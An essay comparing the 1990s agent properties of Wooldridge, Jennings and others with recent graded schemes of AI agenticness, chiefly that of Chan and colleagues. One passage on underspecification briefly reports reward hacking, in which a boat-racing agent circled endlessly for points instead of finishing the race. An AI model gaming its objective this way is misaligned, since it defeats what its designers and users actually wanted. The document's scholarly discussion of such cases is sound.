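# How recent schemes for grading agentic AI compare with the agent properties of the 1990s

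## The agent properties of the 1990s

In computer science, an agent is a program or machine that acts in an environment to achieve goals its designer or user has given it. Under some definitions, the term covers a thermostat as well as a present-day system that uses a language model to plan and carry out long tasks with software tools. Researchers have tried more than once to define what separates an agent from any other program. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) described an agent by four properties: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness.

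Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have returned to the question of what makes a system an agent. Most now treat being an agent as a matter of degree, commonly called "agenticness", and publish schemes that rate a system on several dimensions. These include goal complexity, directness of impact, efficacy and generality. None of these terms appears among the four properties of 1995, but some may be old ideas under new names. To find out which, we need to compare them with the original wording of the 1995 list and with competing definitions from the time, since some ideas missing from the list had already been published elsewhere.

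### Why researchers wanted a definition

Until the mid to late 1980s, mainstream AI researchers gave little thought to how to build an agent. By 1995 the term had spread to people working on data communications, concurrent programs, robotics and user interfaces. Shoham (1993), a computer scientist at Stanford, had already complained that "agent" was "meaningless without reference to a particular notion of agenthood". The products called agents had little in common. In *Agent Software*, Jennings (1995) described a range from the tip wizard in Microsoft's Excel 5 to interconnected expert systems and databases that ran to thousands of lines of code.

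Researchers had trouble defining "agent" partly because they had borrowed the word from everyday language. In *Software agents*, a survey from the laboratories of the telecommunications company BT, Nwana (1996) pointed out that people outside the field talk about travel agents and estate agents but not about "fuzzy logic". Nwana saw no chance of a consensus definition.

Commercial interest made the vagueness more awkward. Wooldridge and Jennings cited a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that the agent industry would be worth about US$3.5 billion worldwide by 2000. In the same year, Jennings cited a British market researcher who expected growth from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion in 2000. Nwana reported a forecast of at least $3.9 billion for the United States and Europe alone, up from an estimated $476 million in 1995, but thought such predictions might be too optimistic. The 1994 and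 1995 figures differ by a factor of about thirteen. Growth is unlikely to explain all of that difference, so the forecasters were probably counting different products as agents.

Wooldridge and Jennings repeated a remark by Carl Hewitt, who had proposed an early model of communicating software "actors" in the 1970s, that agent researchers find the question of what an agent is as embarrassing as AI researchers find the question of what intelligence is. Wooldridge and Jennings argued that disagreement over terminology hardly matters if people are building useful applications, but that without any discussion "agent" might become a "noise" term that anyone could attach to anything. They therefore described two usages, a weak one that they thought few would dispute and a stronger one that they expected to divide people.

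### The four properties of the weak notion

The weak notion applies to a hardware or, more usually, software system that has all four properties. Wooldridge and Jennings offered it as perhaps the most general way people used the term "agent", so it began as a description of usage. Jennings later made a stronger claim when he restated the list and called the four properties necessary conditions, which means that a system lacking any of them is not an agent.

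Autonomy has two parts. Agents operate "without the direct intervention of humans or others", and they have "some kind of control over their actions and internal state". A payroll job that starts on a timer meets only the first condition, because it runs with nobody touching it but has no control over whether it runs. Wooldridge's 1999 textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* gives the clearest account of the second condition by comparing agents with the objects of object-oriented programming. It quotes a slogan for the difference: "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." An object bundles data with the procedures, or methods, that work on the data. The programmer can make the data private, and in that sense the object controls its own state. But once the programmer makes a method public, any other object can run it at will. An agent receives a request and uses its own decision procedure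 to determine whether to act on it.

The definition rules out "direct" intervention, so a person cannot steer each step, but it seems to permit someone to watch from a distance and stop the system if needed. It also requires "some kind of control" without setting a minimum. Jennings loosened the wording further, saying that agents should perform most of their problem solving without direct intervention and have "a degree of control" over their actions and state.

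Social ability means that agents interact with other agents, and possibly with humans, through some kind of agent-communication language. The definition treats other programs as the expected partners and mentions people only in parentheses. Wooldridge later warned that exchanging data, which millions of computers do every day, is not enough to make them social. He had in mind something closer to negotiation, in which an agent may need to reason about other agents' goals and do something it would not otherwise do, such as pay, to win their cooperation. Jennings had asked for both a means of communicating requirements and an internal mechanism for deciding when interaction is appropriate, whether in making requests or in judging incoming ones.

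Reactivity is the ability to perceive an environment and respond "in a timely fashion" to changes in it. For Wooldridge and Jennings, the environment can be the physical world, a user behind a graphical interface, a collection of other agents, the Internet, or several of these at once. A system that notices a change but computes the right response an hour too late is not reactive under this definition.

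Pro-activeness also combines two requirements, that the agent pursue goals and that it take the initiative as well as respond to events. In one of the imagined scenes that open the 1995 survey, a personal digital assistant learns that a conference has accepted its user's paper and starts to look up travel options without being asked. Jennings gave a working example from electricity distribution. A control system can deal with network faults as they arise, but a proactive one would also switch out overloaded lines and reroute the power before anything fails.

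In his chapter, Wooldridge explains why initiative matters to this definition. Goal-directed behaviour alone is easy to build, since every ordinary procedure in Pascal or C has it. The programmer specifies the conditions under which the procedure works and the result it should produce, which is its goal. A compiler works this way, and there is no need to call it an agent. This approach assumes that the environment stays the same while the procedure runs and that the goal remains worth pursuing until it finishes. Where other processes can change the environment, neither assumption is safe, so the system must also be reactive. Yet a system that reacts to everything never stays with a goal long enough to reach it. Wooldridge regarded balancing the two as one of the central problems of agent design, and as essentially unsolved. Reactivity and pro-activeness are therefore separate entries on the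 list that partly conflict, which matters when a newer scheme covers both with a single dimension.

### The strong notion and the optional attributes

Some researchers, especially in AI, thought the four properties were not enough. The strong notion of agency keeps them and adds that people think of the system, or build it, using concepts they more usually apply to humans. The standard example is Shoham's work, which uses the concepts of knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Others developed emotional agents or gave their programs a cartoon face.

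Wooldridge and Jennings defended describing agents in mental terms against the charge of anthropomorphism. They drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used the name "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour one can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Nearly everything qualifies, however. Shoham's example was a light switch, which one could consistently describe as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. The description is coherent but useless, because we understand the mechanism well enough to do without it. Wooldridge and Jennings concluded that an agent in this sense is a system whose simplest consistent description requires mental terms. These should include at least one attitude concerned with information (belief or knowledge) and at least one that guides action (such as desire, intention or obligation). By this criterion,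 whether a system is an agent depends partly on how much the observer knows, so a program may look like an agent to its user and like a plain mechanism to the engineer who wrote it.

The 1995 survey also recorded four attributes that people sometimes discussed alongside the main list:

- mobility, the ability to move around an electronic network;
- veracity, the assumption that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information;
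- benevolence, the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, so that each will always try to do what others ask of it;
- rationality, the assumption that an agent acts to achieve its goals and does not act to prevent their achievement, as far as its beliefs permit.

Mobility is an ability of the software, but the other three are assumptions that a theorist makes to reason about how agents will behave. Benevolence is hard to reconcile with the part of autonomy that concerns control, since an agent that always tries to do what others ask lacks much of what distinguishes it from an object. Jennings omitted benevolence from his list of desirable extra properties and included adaptability, the ability to modify behaviour over time as conditions change or knowledge grows.

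### Wooldridge's rearrangement of 1999

Four years later Wooldridge kept the four properties but gave them different roles. He now defined an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. Autonomy, he observed, was the only property that was generally agreed on. The other three became the components of flexibility, and an intelligent agent was one capable of flexible autonomous action.

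The change allows some very simple devices to count as agents. Wooldridge's stock example is the thermostat. It senses the room temperature, and its decision procedure has two rules: turn the heating on if the room is too cold, and turn it off if the temperature is right. Turning the heating on may not warm the room, since someone may have left the door open. His software example is *xbiff*, a background program for X Windows that monitors a user's incoming mail and changes a screen icon when there are unread messages. Its environment is other software, and its decision procedure is no more complex than the thermostat's. Both are agents under the 1999 definition, but not intelligent ones. Neither seems likely to have qualified under the 1995 list, which required social ability and initiative.

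MYCIN, a well-known expert system that helped physicians treat blood infections, was far more sophisticated, but complexity of reasoning is not part of the definition. MYCIN does not count as an agent because it received its facts from a user and gave its advice to a user, and so had no direct contact with any environment.

Wooldridge also gave the idea a mathematical form. Let *S* be the set of states that the environment can be in, and *A* the set of actions available to the agent. The agent is then a function

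*action*: *S\** → *A*,

where *S\** is the set of sequences of states. Given the history so far, the function returns the next action. The environment is a second function,

*env*: *S* × *A* → ℘(*S*),

which takes the current state and the chosen action and returns the set of states that could result. If that set always has exactly one member, the environment is deterministic. An agent that ignores its history altogether needs only a function from *S* to *A*, and Wooldridge called such an agent purely reactive. The thermostat is again the example. "Purely reactive" in this technical sense differs from the reactivity of the 1995 list, which concerns responding in good time and allows for as much memory as the designer likes. Nor does the formalism contain anything that corresponds to the absence of human intervention. That condition remains in the verbal definition, where it is harder to pin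 down, and Wooldridge himself conceded that autonomy is a "somewhat tricky concept".

### Franklin and Graesser: agent or program

The main rival to the 1995 list came from Franklin and Graesser (1996). In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, they collected the definitions then in use and asked whether several of them would exclude a payroll program. Some plainly would not, including the one Russell and Norvig (1995) gave in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It counted anything as an agent if one could describe it as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors to act on them. Franklin and Graesser replied that every program is an agent under this definition if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. They had doubts about the 1995 list too, and wondered what it implied for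 a payroll program with a graphical interface and a primitive communication language.

"Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and in a way that affects what it will sense later. The agenda can include goals set by a designer. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally change its later input, and it runs once and then lies idle until it is called again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that watched a person type and corrected errors on the fly might well qualify, so the task alone does not determine whether a program is an agent. The environment also matters, since a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in a dark room.

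After setting this minimum, Franklin and Graesser drew up a table of properties for sorting agents into kinds. Every agent must be reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented (also called "pro-active" or "purposeful") and temporally continuous, meaning that it is a continuously running process. An agent may also be communicative ("socially able"), able to learn, mobile or flexible, meaning that its actions are not scripted, and it may have a "character". Three of the four properties that Wooldridge and Jennings listed in 1995 remain requirements, but social ability now only defines a subclass. Franklin and Graesser accordingly reclassified the Wooldridge and Jennings agent as a "communicative agent".

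The table's short definitions also omit parts of the older ones. "Autonomous" now means having control over one's own actions, with no mention of internal state. "Goal-oriented" now means not simply acting in response to the environment, without the earlier phrase about taking the initiative. These cuts are small, but they show how a property's definition can change while the property stays on the list.

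The definition separates agents from programs reasonably well, but it also counts thermostats and bacteria as agents. The paper acknowledges that this class is too large to be useful until one adds further requirements for a particular purpose.

### Russell and Norvig on autonomy and environments

Russell and Norvig used the word "autonomy" differently, calling a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than knowledge its designer built in, determines its behaviour. In one of their examples, a clockmaker knows that the owner will fly from California to Australia on a certain date and builds in a mechanism to move the hands six hours at the right moment. The clock will show the correct time, but the intelligence belongs to the maker. Their other example is the dung beetle, which plugs the entrance of its nest with a ball of dung. If someone takes the ball away en route,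 the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the entrance. Evolution has built in the assumption that the ball will be there, and the beetle cannot notice when it is not.

Russell and Norvig note in a footnote that "autonomous" had also come to mean something like "not under the immediate control of a human", as with an autonomous land vehicle, and they describe their own sense as stronger. A system can be autonomous in one sense and not the other. A program that looks up every action in a table prepared in advance could run for years with nobody intervening, but Russell and Norvig would grant it no autonomy at all. A system that learns a great deal from experience but waits for a person's approval before each action would rate well by their standard and badly on the first half of the 1995 definition.

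The same chapter contains a classification that later writers found useful, Wooldridge among them. It describes the environment and says nothing directly about the agent:

- An environment is accessible if the agent's sensors give it the complete state of things.
- It is deterministic if the current state and the agents' actions completely fix the next state.
- It is episodic if the quality of an action depends only on the present episode, so that there is no need to think ahead.
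- It is static if nothing changes while the agent deliberates.
- It is discrete if there is a limited number of distinct percepts and actions.

Chess without a clock has all of these features except being episodic, since each move affects later ones. Taxi driving, medical diagnosis and refinery control have none of them. The classification can depend on how one describes the case. Poker, for example, is deterministic only for a player who can keep track of the order of the cards. Russell and Norvig also warned against ranking real environments above artificial ones, since flying a detailed flight simulator is hard for a program, even though inspecting parts on a real conveyor belt in steady light is simple for a robot.

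The 1995 list's definition of reactivity names several possible environments but does not rank them by difficulty. A scheme that grades systems by the complexity of the environments they can handle therefore goes beyond the list's four properties, but not beyond the standard textbook of the same year.

### Whether agency already came in degrees

The four properties of 1995 read as conditions that a system either meets or does not. The weak and strong notions are two usages of the word "agent", not two points on a scale of systems. This wording gives little support to the later claim that the 1995 paper first treated agency as a spectrum. The closest the paper comes to a scale is its report of Dennett's "grades" of intentional system, in which a first-order system has beliefs and desires and a second-order one also has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. Those grades measure the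 depth of a mental description rather than how autonomous or pro-active a system is.

Other writing of the period treated agency more openly as a matter of degree. Russell and Norvig's phrase "to the extent that" allows for degrees of autonomy, and they described the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Franklin and Graesser placed humans and some animals at the high end and the thermostat at the low end. Jennings distinguished three levels of sophistication. "Gopher" agents carry out simple tasks by fixed rules, such as reminding someone of a Monday lecture. "Service performing" agents complete a well-defined task at a user's request, such as finding a flight. "Predictive/proactive" agents volunteer information or services when they seem appropriate. The name of this top level suggests that the lower two are not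 proactive, which is inconsistent with Jennings's claim that proactiveness is a necessary condition of being an agent.

The fullest graded scheme of the decade came from industry. IBM's *Intelligent Agent Resource Manager*, a 1996 technical paper on one component of the company's architecture for distributed computing, describes agents on three dimensions, each defined as a degree. One is intelligence, the degree of reasoning and learned behaviour. The simplest agents have their goals encoded in a script, more intelligent ones reason with a set of rules, and the most sophisticated learn and adapt to the user's objectives and the available resources. Another dimension is mobility, the degree to which agents travel through the network. Static agents do not move, some scripts are sent from one machine to another before they run, and the most mobile agents suspend themselves halfway through a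 task, move with their state and resume elsewhere.

Agency, the remaining dimension, is the degree of autonomy and authority vested in the agent. A diagram marks six steps on this axis, from lowest to highest: asynchrony (running without waiting on the user), representing a user, and interacting with data, applications, services and other agents. Most of the axis therefore measures what the agent can interact with, so IBM's "agency" combines the autonomy and social ability of the 1995 list. It also includes authority, which means that somebody has granted the agent power to act. None of the four properties covers this, because Wooldridge and Jennings described what an agent can do without intervention, not who permits it.

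The same diagram contains an L-shaped line labelled "Threshold of Intelligent Agency", and software below it does not count as an intelligent agent. IBM thus combined a minimum requirement with degrees above it. According to IBM, most agents then in use were static programs with some reasoning, and the software described in the paper did not yet interact with other agents. In the paper's worked example, a news reader, a timer signals the half-hour, one rule makes the agent fetch new articles, and another files an article on Java security in the right folder. A more proactive version, which IBM regarded as future work, would handle an unfamiliar subject by querying the agents of users with similar interests about how they had handled it.

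It is debatable how far this anticipates the schemes of the 2020s. IBM named the steps on its axes but gave no procedure for placing a given program on them, and the paper was a guide for customers and software vendors planning purchases and products. Still, it shows that degrees of agency on several separate axes, with a threshold, were in print by 1996. Grading in itself is therefore not something the newer schemes added to the thinking of the 1990s, although it is a departure from the 1995 list.

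### Renamed, split, added, dropped

The sources of the 1990s had already begun to rework the four properties, and each did so differently.

| Property in the 1995 list | Jennings | Franklin and Graesser | Nwana | Wooldridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Kept, as "a degree of control" and independence in most tasks | Compulsory | Kept, and enlarged to include pro-activeness | Makes a system an agent |
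| Social ability | Kept, with a mechanism for deciding when to interact | Optional, as "communicative" | Kept, as a precondition of cooperation | One part of flexibility |
| Reactivity | Kept, as "responsiveness" | Compulsory | Absent from the minimal list | One part of flexibility |
| Pro-activeness | Kept, with "opportunistic" added | Compulsory, as "goal-oriented" | Treated as an element of autonomy | One part of flexibility |
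| Further requirement | None | Temporal continuity | Learning | Flexibility, for an intelligent agent only |

Four labels describe most of the differences between the 1995 list and a newer scheme: renamed, split, added and dropped. A property is renamed if the newer scheme uses a different word for the same idea, as when reactivity became responsiveness within a single year. It is split if the scheme divides it among several dimensions. IBM's axes come close to splitting pro-activeness, since carrying out the user's goals counts towards intelligence and running without waiting for the user counts towards agency. A dimension is added if nothing in the 1995 list corresponds to it, as with learning, which Nwana included in a minimal list of three attributes with autonomy and cooperation. A property is dropped if the newer scheme has no counterpart for it, as Nwana's list has none for timely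 reaction.

Nwana treated pro-activeness as an element of autonomy, so pro-activeness lost its separate entry but should not be counted as dropped. Properties have to be compared by their definitions, because the same word can have different meanings. Nwana's typology includes "reactive" agents, for example, but these work by stimulus and response without an internal symbolic model of their environment, and they are not required to respond in good time. Russell and Norvig's autonomy shares its name with the first property of the 1995 list, but its definition depends on learning from experience, so it would count as an addition.

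## Chan and colleagues, 2023: underspecification, direct impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning

In June 2023, Chan, Salganik and colleagues published a scheme in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that was meant to help identify harms from machine learning before they happened. They presented the work at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency whose community had already documented harms from algorithms in health care, finance and policing. They expected engineers to go on building increasingly agentic software, and worried about the results. The lists of the 1990s had a different purpose, since Wooldridge and Jennings were surveying a kind of software that engineers hoped to build.

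Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They cite an article that describes algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer", a description they accept for many purposes but think misleading for systems that learn. They also distinguish agency from bugs, which result from designers' mistakes. An agentic system can surprise its designers without any mistake on their part, because they left it to find its own way to a goal.

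Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree. They name four characteristics, and the more of these a system has, "particularly in combination", the more agency they attribute to it. Their account covers only algorithmic systems, not people, and makes no claim about consciousness or moral agency. It does not weight the characteristics, so if one system plans further ahead and another acts more directly, the scheme does not determine which is more agentic. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Dung adopted two of the four characteristics in his own account and gave a rule for comparison. Under this rule, one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some, so systems that each lead on a different dimension remain unranked.

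### The four characteristics

Each characteristic is a matter of degree:

- Underspecification is how far a system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers provide "without a concrete specification of how" to do it.
- Directness of impact is how far the system's actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
- Goal-directedness is how far the system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve "a particular quantifiable objective".
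- Long-term planning is how far people have designed or trained the system to make decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, to make predictions over a long time horizon, or both.

The paper defines goal-directedness by how a system behaves, whatever its history, but defines long-term planning by what people designed or trained the system to do. The second definition fits badly with the paper's later warning about "emergent agency" that nobody built in. One of its examples is that large language models are much better at sequential reasoning when the prompt includes the phrase "let's think step-by-step". Under a strict reading of the long-term planning definition, the ability to plan would not count in a model that developers trained only to predict text.

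The definition of planning also includes prediction alone, so a climate model that forecasts temperatures for the next century would satisfy that part of it, even though the model makes no decisions. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic products, adopted the four characteristics but reworded this one to require that a system construct plans and execute them step by step. The new wording excludes the climate model, but it no longer mentions a long horizon.

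### A literature review done in two ways

Chan and colleagues illustrate an increase in agency by comparing two ways of compiling a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, clicks on results, reads the papers, looks through their bibliographies, records what is relevant and edits the text. With a more agentic system, the user enters only the topic, and the system looks through related work on the internet by itself. At the time, WebGPT, a language model OpenAI had trained to browse the web, could do this to some extent.

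The paper does not score the example on the four characteristics, but not all of them seem to increase. Underspecification clearly does, because the user provides a topic and no procedure. Planning does too, because which paper to open next depends on what the earlier ones contained. Directness of impact is harder to judge. Nobody intervenes between the request and the finished review, but the system does little beyond producing a document, and a reader still decides what to do with it. Goal-directedness may not increase at all, because a search engine already ranks pages by a numerical score and there is no agreed numerical measure of a literature review's quality.

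With the second system, the user would not need to specify which papers are relevant, and Chan and colleagues add that the user would not be able to. If the system leaves out an important paper, the user may never find out.

### Sources in economics and AI

Three of the characteristics come from principal-agent theory, the part of economics that deals with delegation. A principal gives a task to an agent who has different incentives and information, as when shareholders delegate the running of a company to its managers. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principal and algorithmic systems as the agent. Directness of impact comes from the agent acting on the principal's behalf. Long-term planning comes from the principal's goals, which may lie far in the future. Underspecification comes from the principal not telling the agent how to complete the task.

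Economists study delegation largely because an agent's incentives may differ from its principal's, and Chan and colleagues maintain in a footnote that it is coherent to speak of an algorithm's incentives. Yet none of their four characteristics measures how far those incentives diverge from what people want, so a system could score highly on all four and serve its principal perfectly. The 1995 survey also left benevolence, the opposite assumption, off its main list.

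The other source is a later edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which defines a rational agent as one that selects the action it expects to do best on a performance measure, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. Chan and colleagues find goal-directedness and underspecification in the book's account. Goal-directedness presumably comes from the performance measure, and underspecification from the demand that an agent learn rather than depend on its designer's knowledge. Chan and colleagues leave out rationality, so a system can be highly agentic and still choose badly.

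Their review of earlier work also covers philosophy, psychology and sociology, but does not discuss the 1995 list. There is no sign that their properties came from that list, so any match between the two has to rest on the definitions.

### How "underspecification" changed its meaning

The word "underspecification" came with a citation to D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, who used it for a fault. They were writing about machine-learning pipelines, the procedures that take in training data and return a trained model, or predictor. A pipeline usually chooses a predictor *f* by making its expected error on the training distribution as small as it can:

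*R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)].

Here *X* is an input, *Y* its correct label, and ℓ the penalty for predicting *f*(*X*) when the label is *Y*. The pipeline is underspecified if many predictors have almost equally low error, as a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations has many solutions. Because error doesn't distinguish these predictors, the pipeline returns an arbitrary one.

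D'Amour and colleagues showed that the choice matters by retraining models while varying only details such as the random seed, the number used to start the random parts of training. The resulting models did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests of particular kinds of behaviour. This happened in every application they tried, including medical imaging and predictions from electronic health records.

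D'Amour and colleagues use "underspecification" for a problem in the training pipeline, where people have specified too little and ought to specify more. Chan and colleagues borrow the word to describe how well a finished system copes when people specify little, an ability that makes it both useful and risky. In both senses, many solutions fit the request, and the request does not determine which one people get. Chan and colleagues note that a more agentic system has a larger space of solutions to search, and they cite the apparently confusing move 37 that AlphaGo played in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

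*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) still uses the older sense, listing underspecification of a task among the causes of "specification gaming", in which a system meets the letter of a request in a way nobody wanted. Chan and colleagues describe a case of this, which they call reward hacking. A system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the course and turned in circles indefinitely, collecting points without finishing the race. Both senses of "underspecification" apply here, because the system was good at reaching a goal without instructions and its designers had described the goal badly.

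### Autonomy and the factory robot

Only half of the 1995 list has a counterpart among the four characteristics:

| Property in the 1995 list | Part of its definition | Nearest characteristic in Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No direct intervention by others | Directness of impact |
| Autonomy | Some control over actions and internal state | Underspecification, for the choice of means |
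| Pro-activeness | Goal-directed behaviour | Goal-directedness; long-term planning |
| Pro-activeness | Taking the initiative | Underspecification, in part |
| Reactivity | Timely response to changes | None |
| Social ability | Interaction through a communication language | None |

Chan and colleagues write that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, overlaps with their other three characteristics, and "combines distinct phenomena" that they want to distinguish. They quote George Bekey's robotics textbook, which defines autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period. This resembles the first half of the 1995 definition, with a length of time added.

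That half does match directness of impact well, since both rule out human intervention in almost the same words. But directness also requires an effect on the world, and a program can run unattended for a year without affecting anything outside its own memory. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction, treating whether an agent seeks approval as more a matter of autonomy and whether it modifies its environment through tools as more a matter of agency.

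The four characteristics only partly cover the second half of the 1995 definition, control over one's own actions and internal state. A system that scores highly on underspecification chooses how to reach a goal, but its operators or designers provide the goal. Wooldridge's agent, unlike an object, could also decide whether to act on a request. The four characteristics split up autonomy and leave out that decision.

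Chan and colleagues use factory robots to show that autonomy and agency differ. They say that many of these robots are highly autonomous but work strictly within a factory and affect only the intended outcome, such as the product. They conclude that the robots "are autonomous but do not have agency".

Because the scheme is graded, it should give some agency to a robot that welds car doors. The robot alters the world with nobody in between, so its impact is direct. It also behaves as if someone had designed it to place welds within a numerical tolerance, so it is goal-directed. If an engineer has programmed every movement, it scores low on underspecification and long-term planning.

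The reason given for excluding the robot, its confinement to a factory, is also a problem, because confinement limits how far the robot's effects spread and none of the four characteristics measures that. Directness of impact concerns whether an action takes effect without a human intervening, however small the effect is. The example does show that autonomy is not enough for a high degree of agency, but underspecification explains this better than confinement does. The example also cannot separate autonomy from directness of impact, because the robot has a high degree of both.

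Writers in the 1990s had made a similar distinction. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) classed process control systems, from thermostats to nuclear reactor controllers, as autonomous but not as agents, because they lacked flexible action. Wooldridge's 1999 chapter required flexible action only of intelligent agents. The 1998 paper's reason excludes even a reactor controller, which the argument from confinement would not, because the controller's failure could do damage far beyond the plant.

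Autonomy and agency have proved difficult to keep apart in practice. Chan and colleagues describe rules that keep a human in the decision loop of autonomous weapons as ensuring that "all agency rests with human controllers", which makes agency sound like little more than directness of impact. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the successor to the earlier catalogue, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) drew on the 2023 scheme and later ones, and made autonomy a required criterion again. They turned directness of impact into "environmental interaction", which a product satisfies if it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools, and they made the ability to handle underspecified instructions part of generality. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), which reports experiments on how people judge AI's causal role, uses "agent" and "autonomy"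 almost interchangeably, on the grounds that autonomy was the only component of agency the experiments varied.

### Pro-activeness, reactivity and social ability

Chan and colleagues divide the goal-directed part of pro-activeness into goal-directedness, which covers having an objective, and long-term planning, which covers pursuing it through a series of decisions that depend on one another. The division is useful because a system can pursue a goal with hardly any planning, as a chess program does when it looks only one move ahead.

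Initiative is harder to place in this scheme, which grades what a system does with a goal and not who starts the work. The 1995 survey's digital assistant, which looked up travel options unasked, could receive the same four scores as one that waited for the instruction "find me a flight". One could reply that the first assistant was also following an instruction, a standing request to help its user, and that working out when to act on such a vague request is a form of underspecification. On that view, whether a system takes the initiative depends on how broadly one describes its goal. Dung avoids this difficulty by treating autonomy as a separate dimension, which at minimum requires a system to be able to start acting on its own. A video-game character that keeps moving unprompted meets this minimum, but ChatGPT does not because it waits for a prompt.

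The 2023 scheme has no dimension for reactivity, although the paper's introduction mentions the "autonomous, responsive, and interactive qualities" of systems that learn. A system that reaches goals without detailed instructions usually has to observe its surroundings, so underspecification implies some responsiveness, but not the timely responses that the 1995 definition required. Jennings and colleagues described how a system can plan well but respond too late. A system has "calculative rationality" if the action it eventually takes would have been the best one when it began to deliberate. By the time it acts, the situation may have changed. Early planning programs often failed in this way, and researchers turned to simpler designs that reacted faster. A system with the same weakness could score very well on long-term planning in the 2023 scheme, with no deduction for slow responses.

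Social ability has no dimension either, which is noticeable in the paper's example of Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy. Cicero negotiates with other players in ordinary language, much as agents were meant to under the 1995 definition, but Chan and colleagues present it as progress in pursuing goals that require long-horizon planning. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, discusses risks from many agents interacting, such as the feedback between trading algorithms in the "flash crash" of 2010. Its definition of agency, however, still condenses the original four characteristics and adds nothing about interaction. A later section discusses why newer schemes leave social ability out.

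### Whether "acts as if" excludes anything

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could agree on a threshold of agency and forbid systems above it in sectors such as energy, finance, health care and criminal justice. They also call for metrics, which such a threshold would need. Goal-directedness as they define it is difficult to measure, because almost anything acts as if someone had designed it to achieve some quantifiable objective. A thermostat, for example, acts as if it were minimising the gap between two temperatures. Describing agents in mental terms raised the same problem in the 1990s, since such descriptions fit even a light switch.

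In machine learning, the phrase is even less useful for telling systems apart. Developers train an image classifier to minimise a numerical error, which is a quantifiable objective, so it behaves as if trained for one. Yet the 2024 paper gives image classifiers as an example of systems with low agency, so the low rating must come from the other three characteristics. The word "quantifiable" may also wrongly lower the ratings of capable agents, since many goals people would give them, such as writing a good literature review, have no obvious measure. *The AI Agent Index* drops the word and requires only that a system act as if it is pursuing a particular objective.

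Other researchers have tried to make the "as if" criterion stricter. Dung attributes a goal to a system only when doing so helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. This excludes tables and pocket calculators but includes chess programs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns a similar idea into a numerical measure. For a stated objective, it models how agents at every level of competence would behave if they pursued it, then measures how well those models predict the system's behaviour. A system that always does as badly as possible can score as highly as one that always does as well as possible, since neither result is likely to be an accident.

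*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that behavioural definitions are too permissive unless one qualifies them. Its example is a stone that craves cheese. The stone can do nothing to get cheese, so it behaves just as a perfect cheese-seeker in its position would. The 2024 measure addresses this by giving a score of zero for any objective that a system cannot affect, as with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. The critics respond that whether a system can affect an objective depends on how one formalises the case. The extent to which a system "acts as if" it has a goal can still be a matter of degree, but only after someone has specified the objective and what to compare the behaviour with. Chan and colleagues specify neither, so their definition of goal-directedness excludes very little.

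### Whether calling a system an agent shifts the blame

Chan and colleagues expected some readers to object that calling software an agent distracts from the people responsible for it. Critics they cite call AI agency a myth. On this view, describing software in human terms makes it seem to have arisen without human intervention and hides the often exploitative labour that went into it.

They agree about the danger but argue that agency and responsibility are separate. They return to the relation between principal and agent, using employment as an example. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and calling the employee an agent does not excuse anyone. They add that blaming individuals is not enough, because economic incentives and company culture also influence what developers do. They also argue that people who think AI agency is impossible will not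 recognise when they are giving up their own agency to a machine.

The reply succeeds as a matter of definition, since none of the four characteristics assigns blame. But the paper has little evidence on whether the word "agent" changes whom people blame in practice. It cites a survey in which respondents tended to hold developers morally responsible, but the robots in that survey were fictional. The comparison with employment also has a weakness. Negligent hiring depends on what the employer should have known, and the more freely a system chooses how to reach a goal, the harder it may be to show that a developer should have foreseen the method that caused harm.

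Tollon, discussing an earlier account by Johnson and Noorman, partly supports the choice of words. He has no problem with "acting for" agency, in which a system acts on somebody's behalf, and this is close to the sense that Chan and colleagues take from economics. He has reservations about "autonomous agency", because "autonomy" has both an engineering sense and a moral sense that is traditionally a basis for responsibility. On this argument, "autonomy" is more likely than "agent" to mislead people about blame. Staufer and colleagues restored autonomy to their criteria and added a footnote explaining that they mean only automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition.

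## OpenAI, 2023: complex goals, complex environments, adaptability and independent execution

In December 2023, six months after Chan and colleagues presented their scheme, OpenAI published a different one in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The white paper took the phrase "agentic AI systems" from Chan and colleagues but had a more practical aim, which was to get developers, companies and users to agree on who should do what to keep such systems safe.

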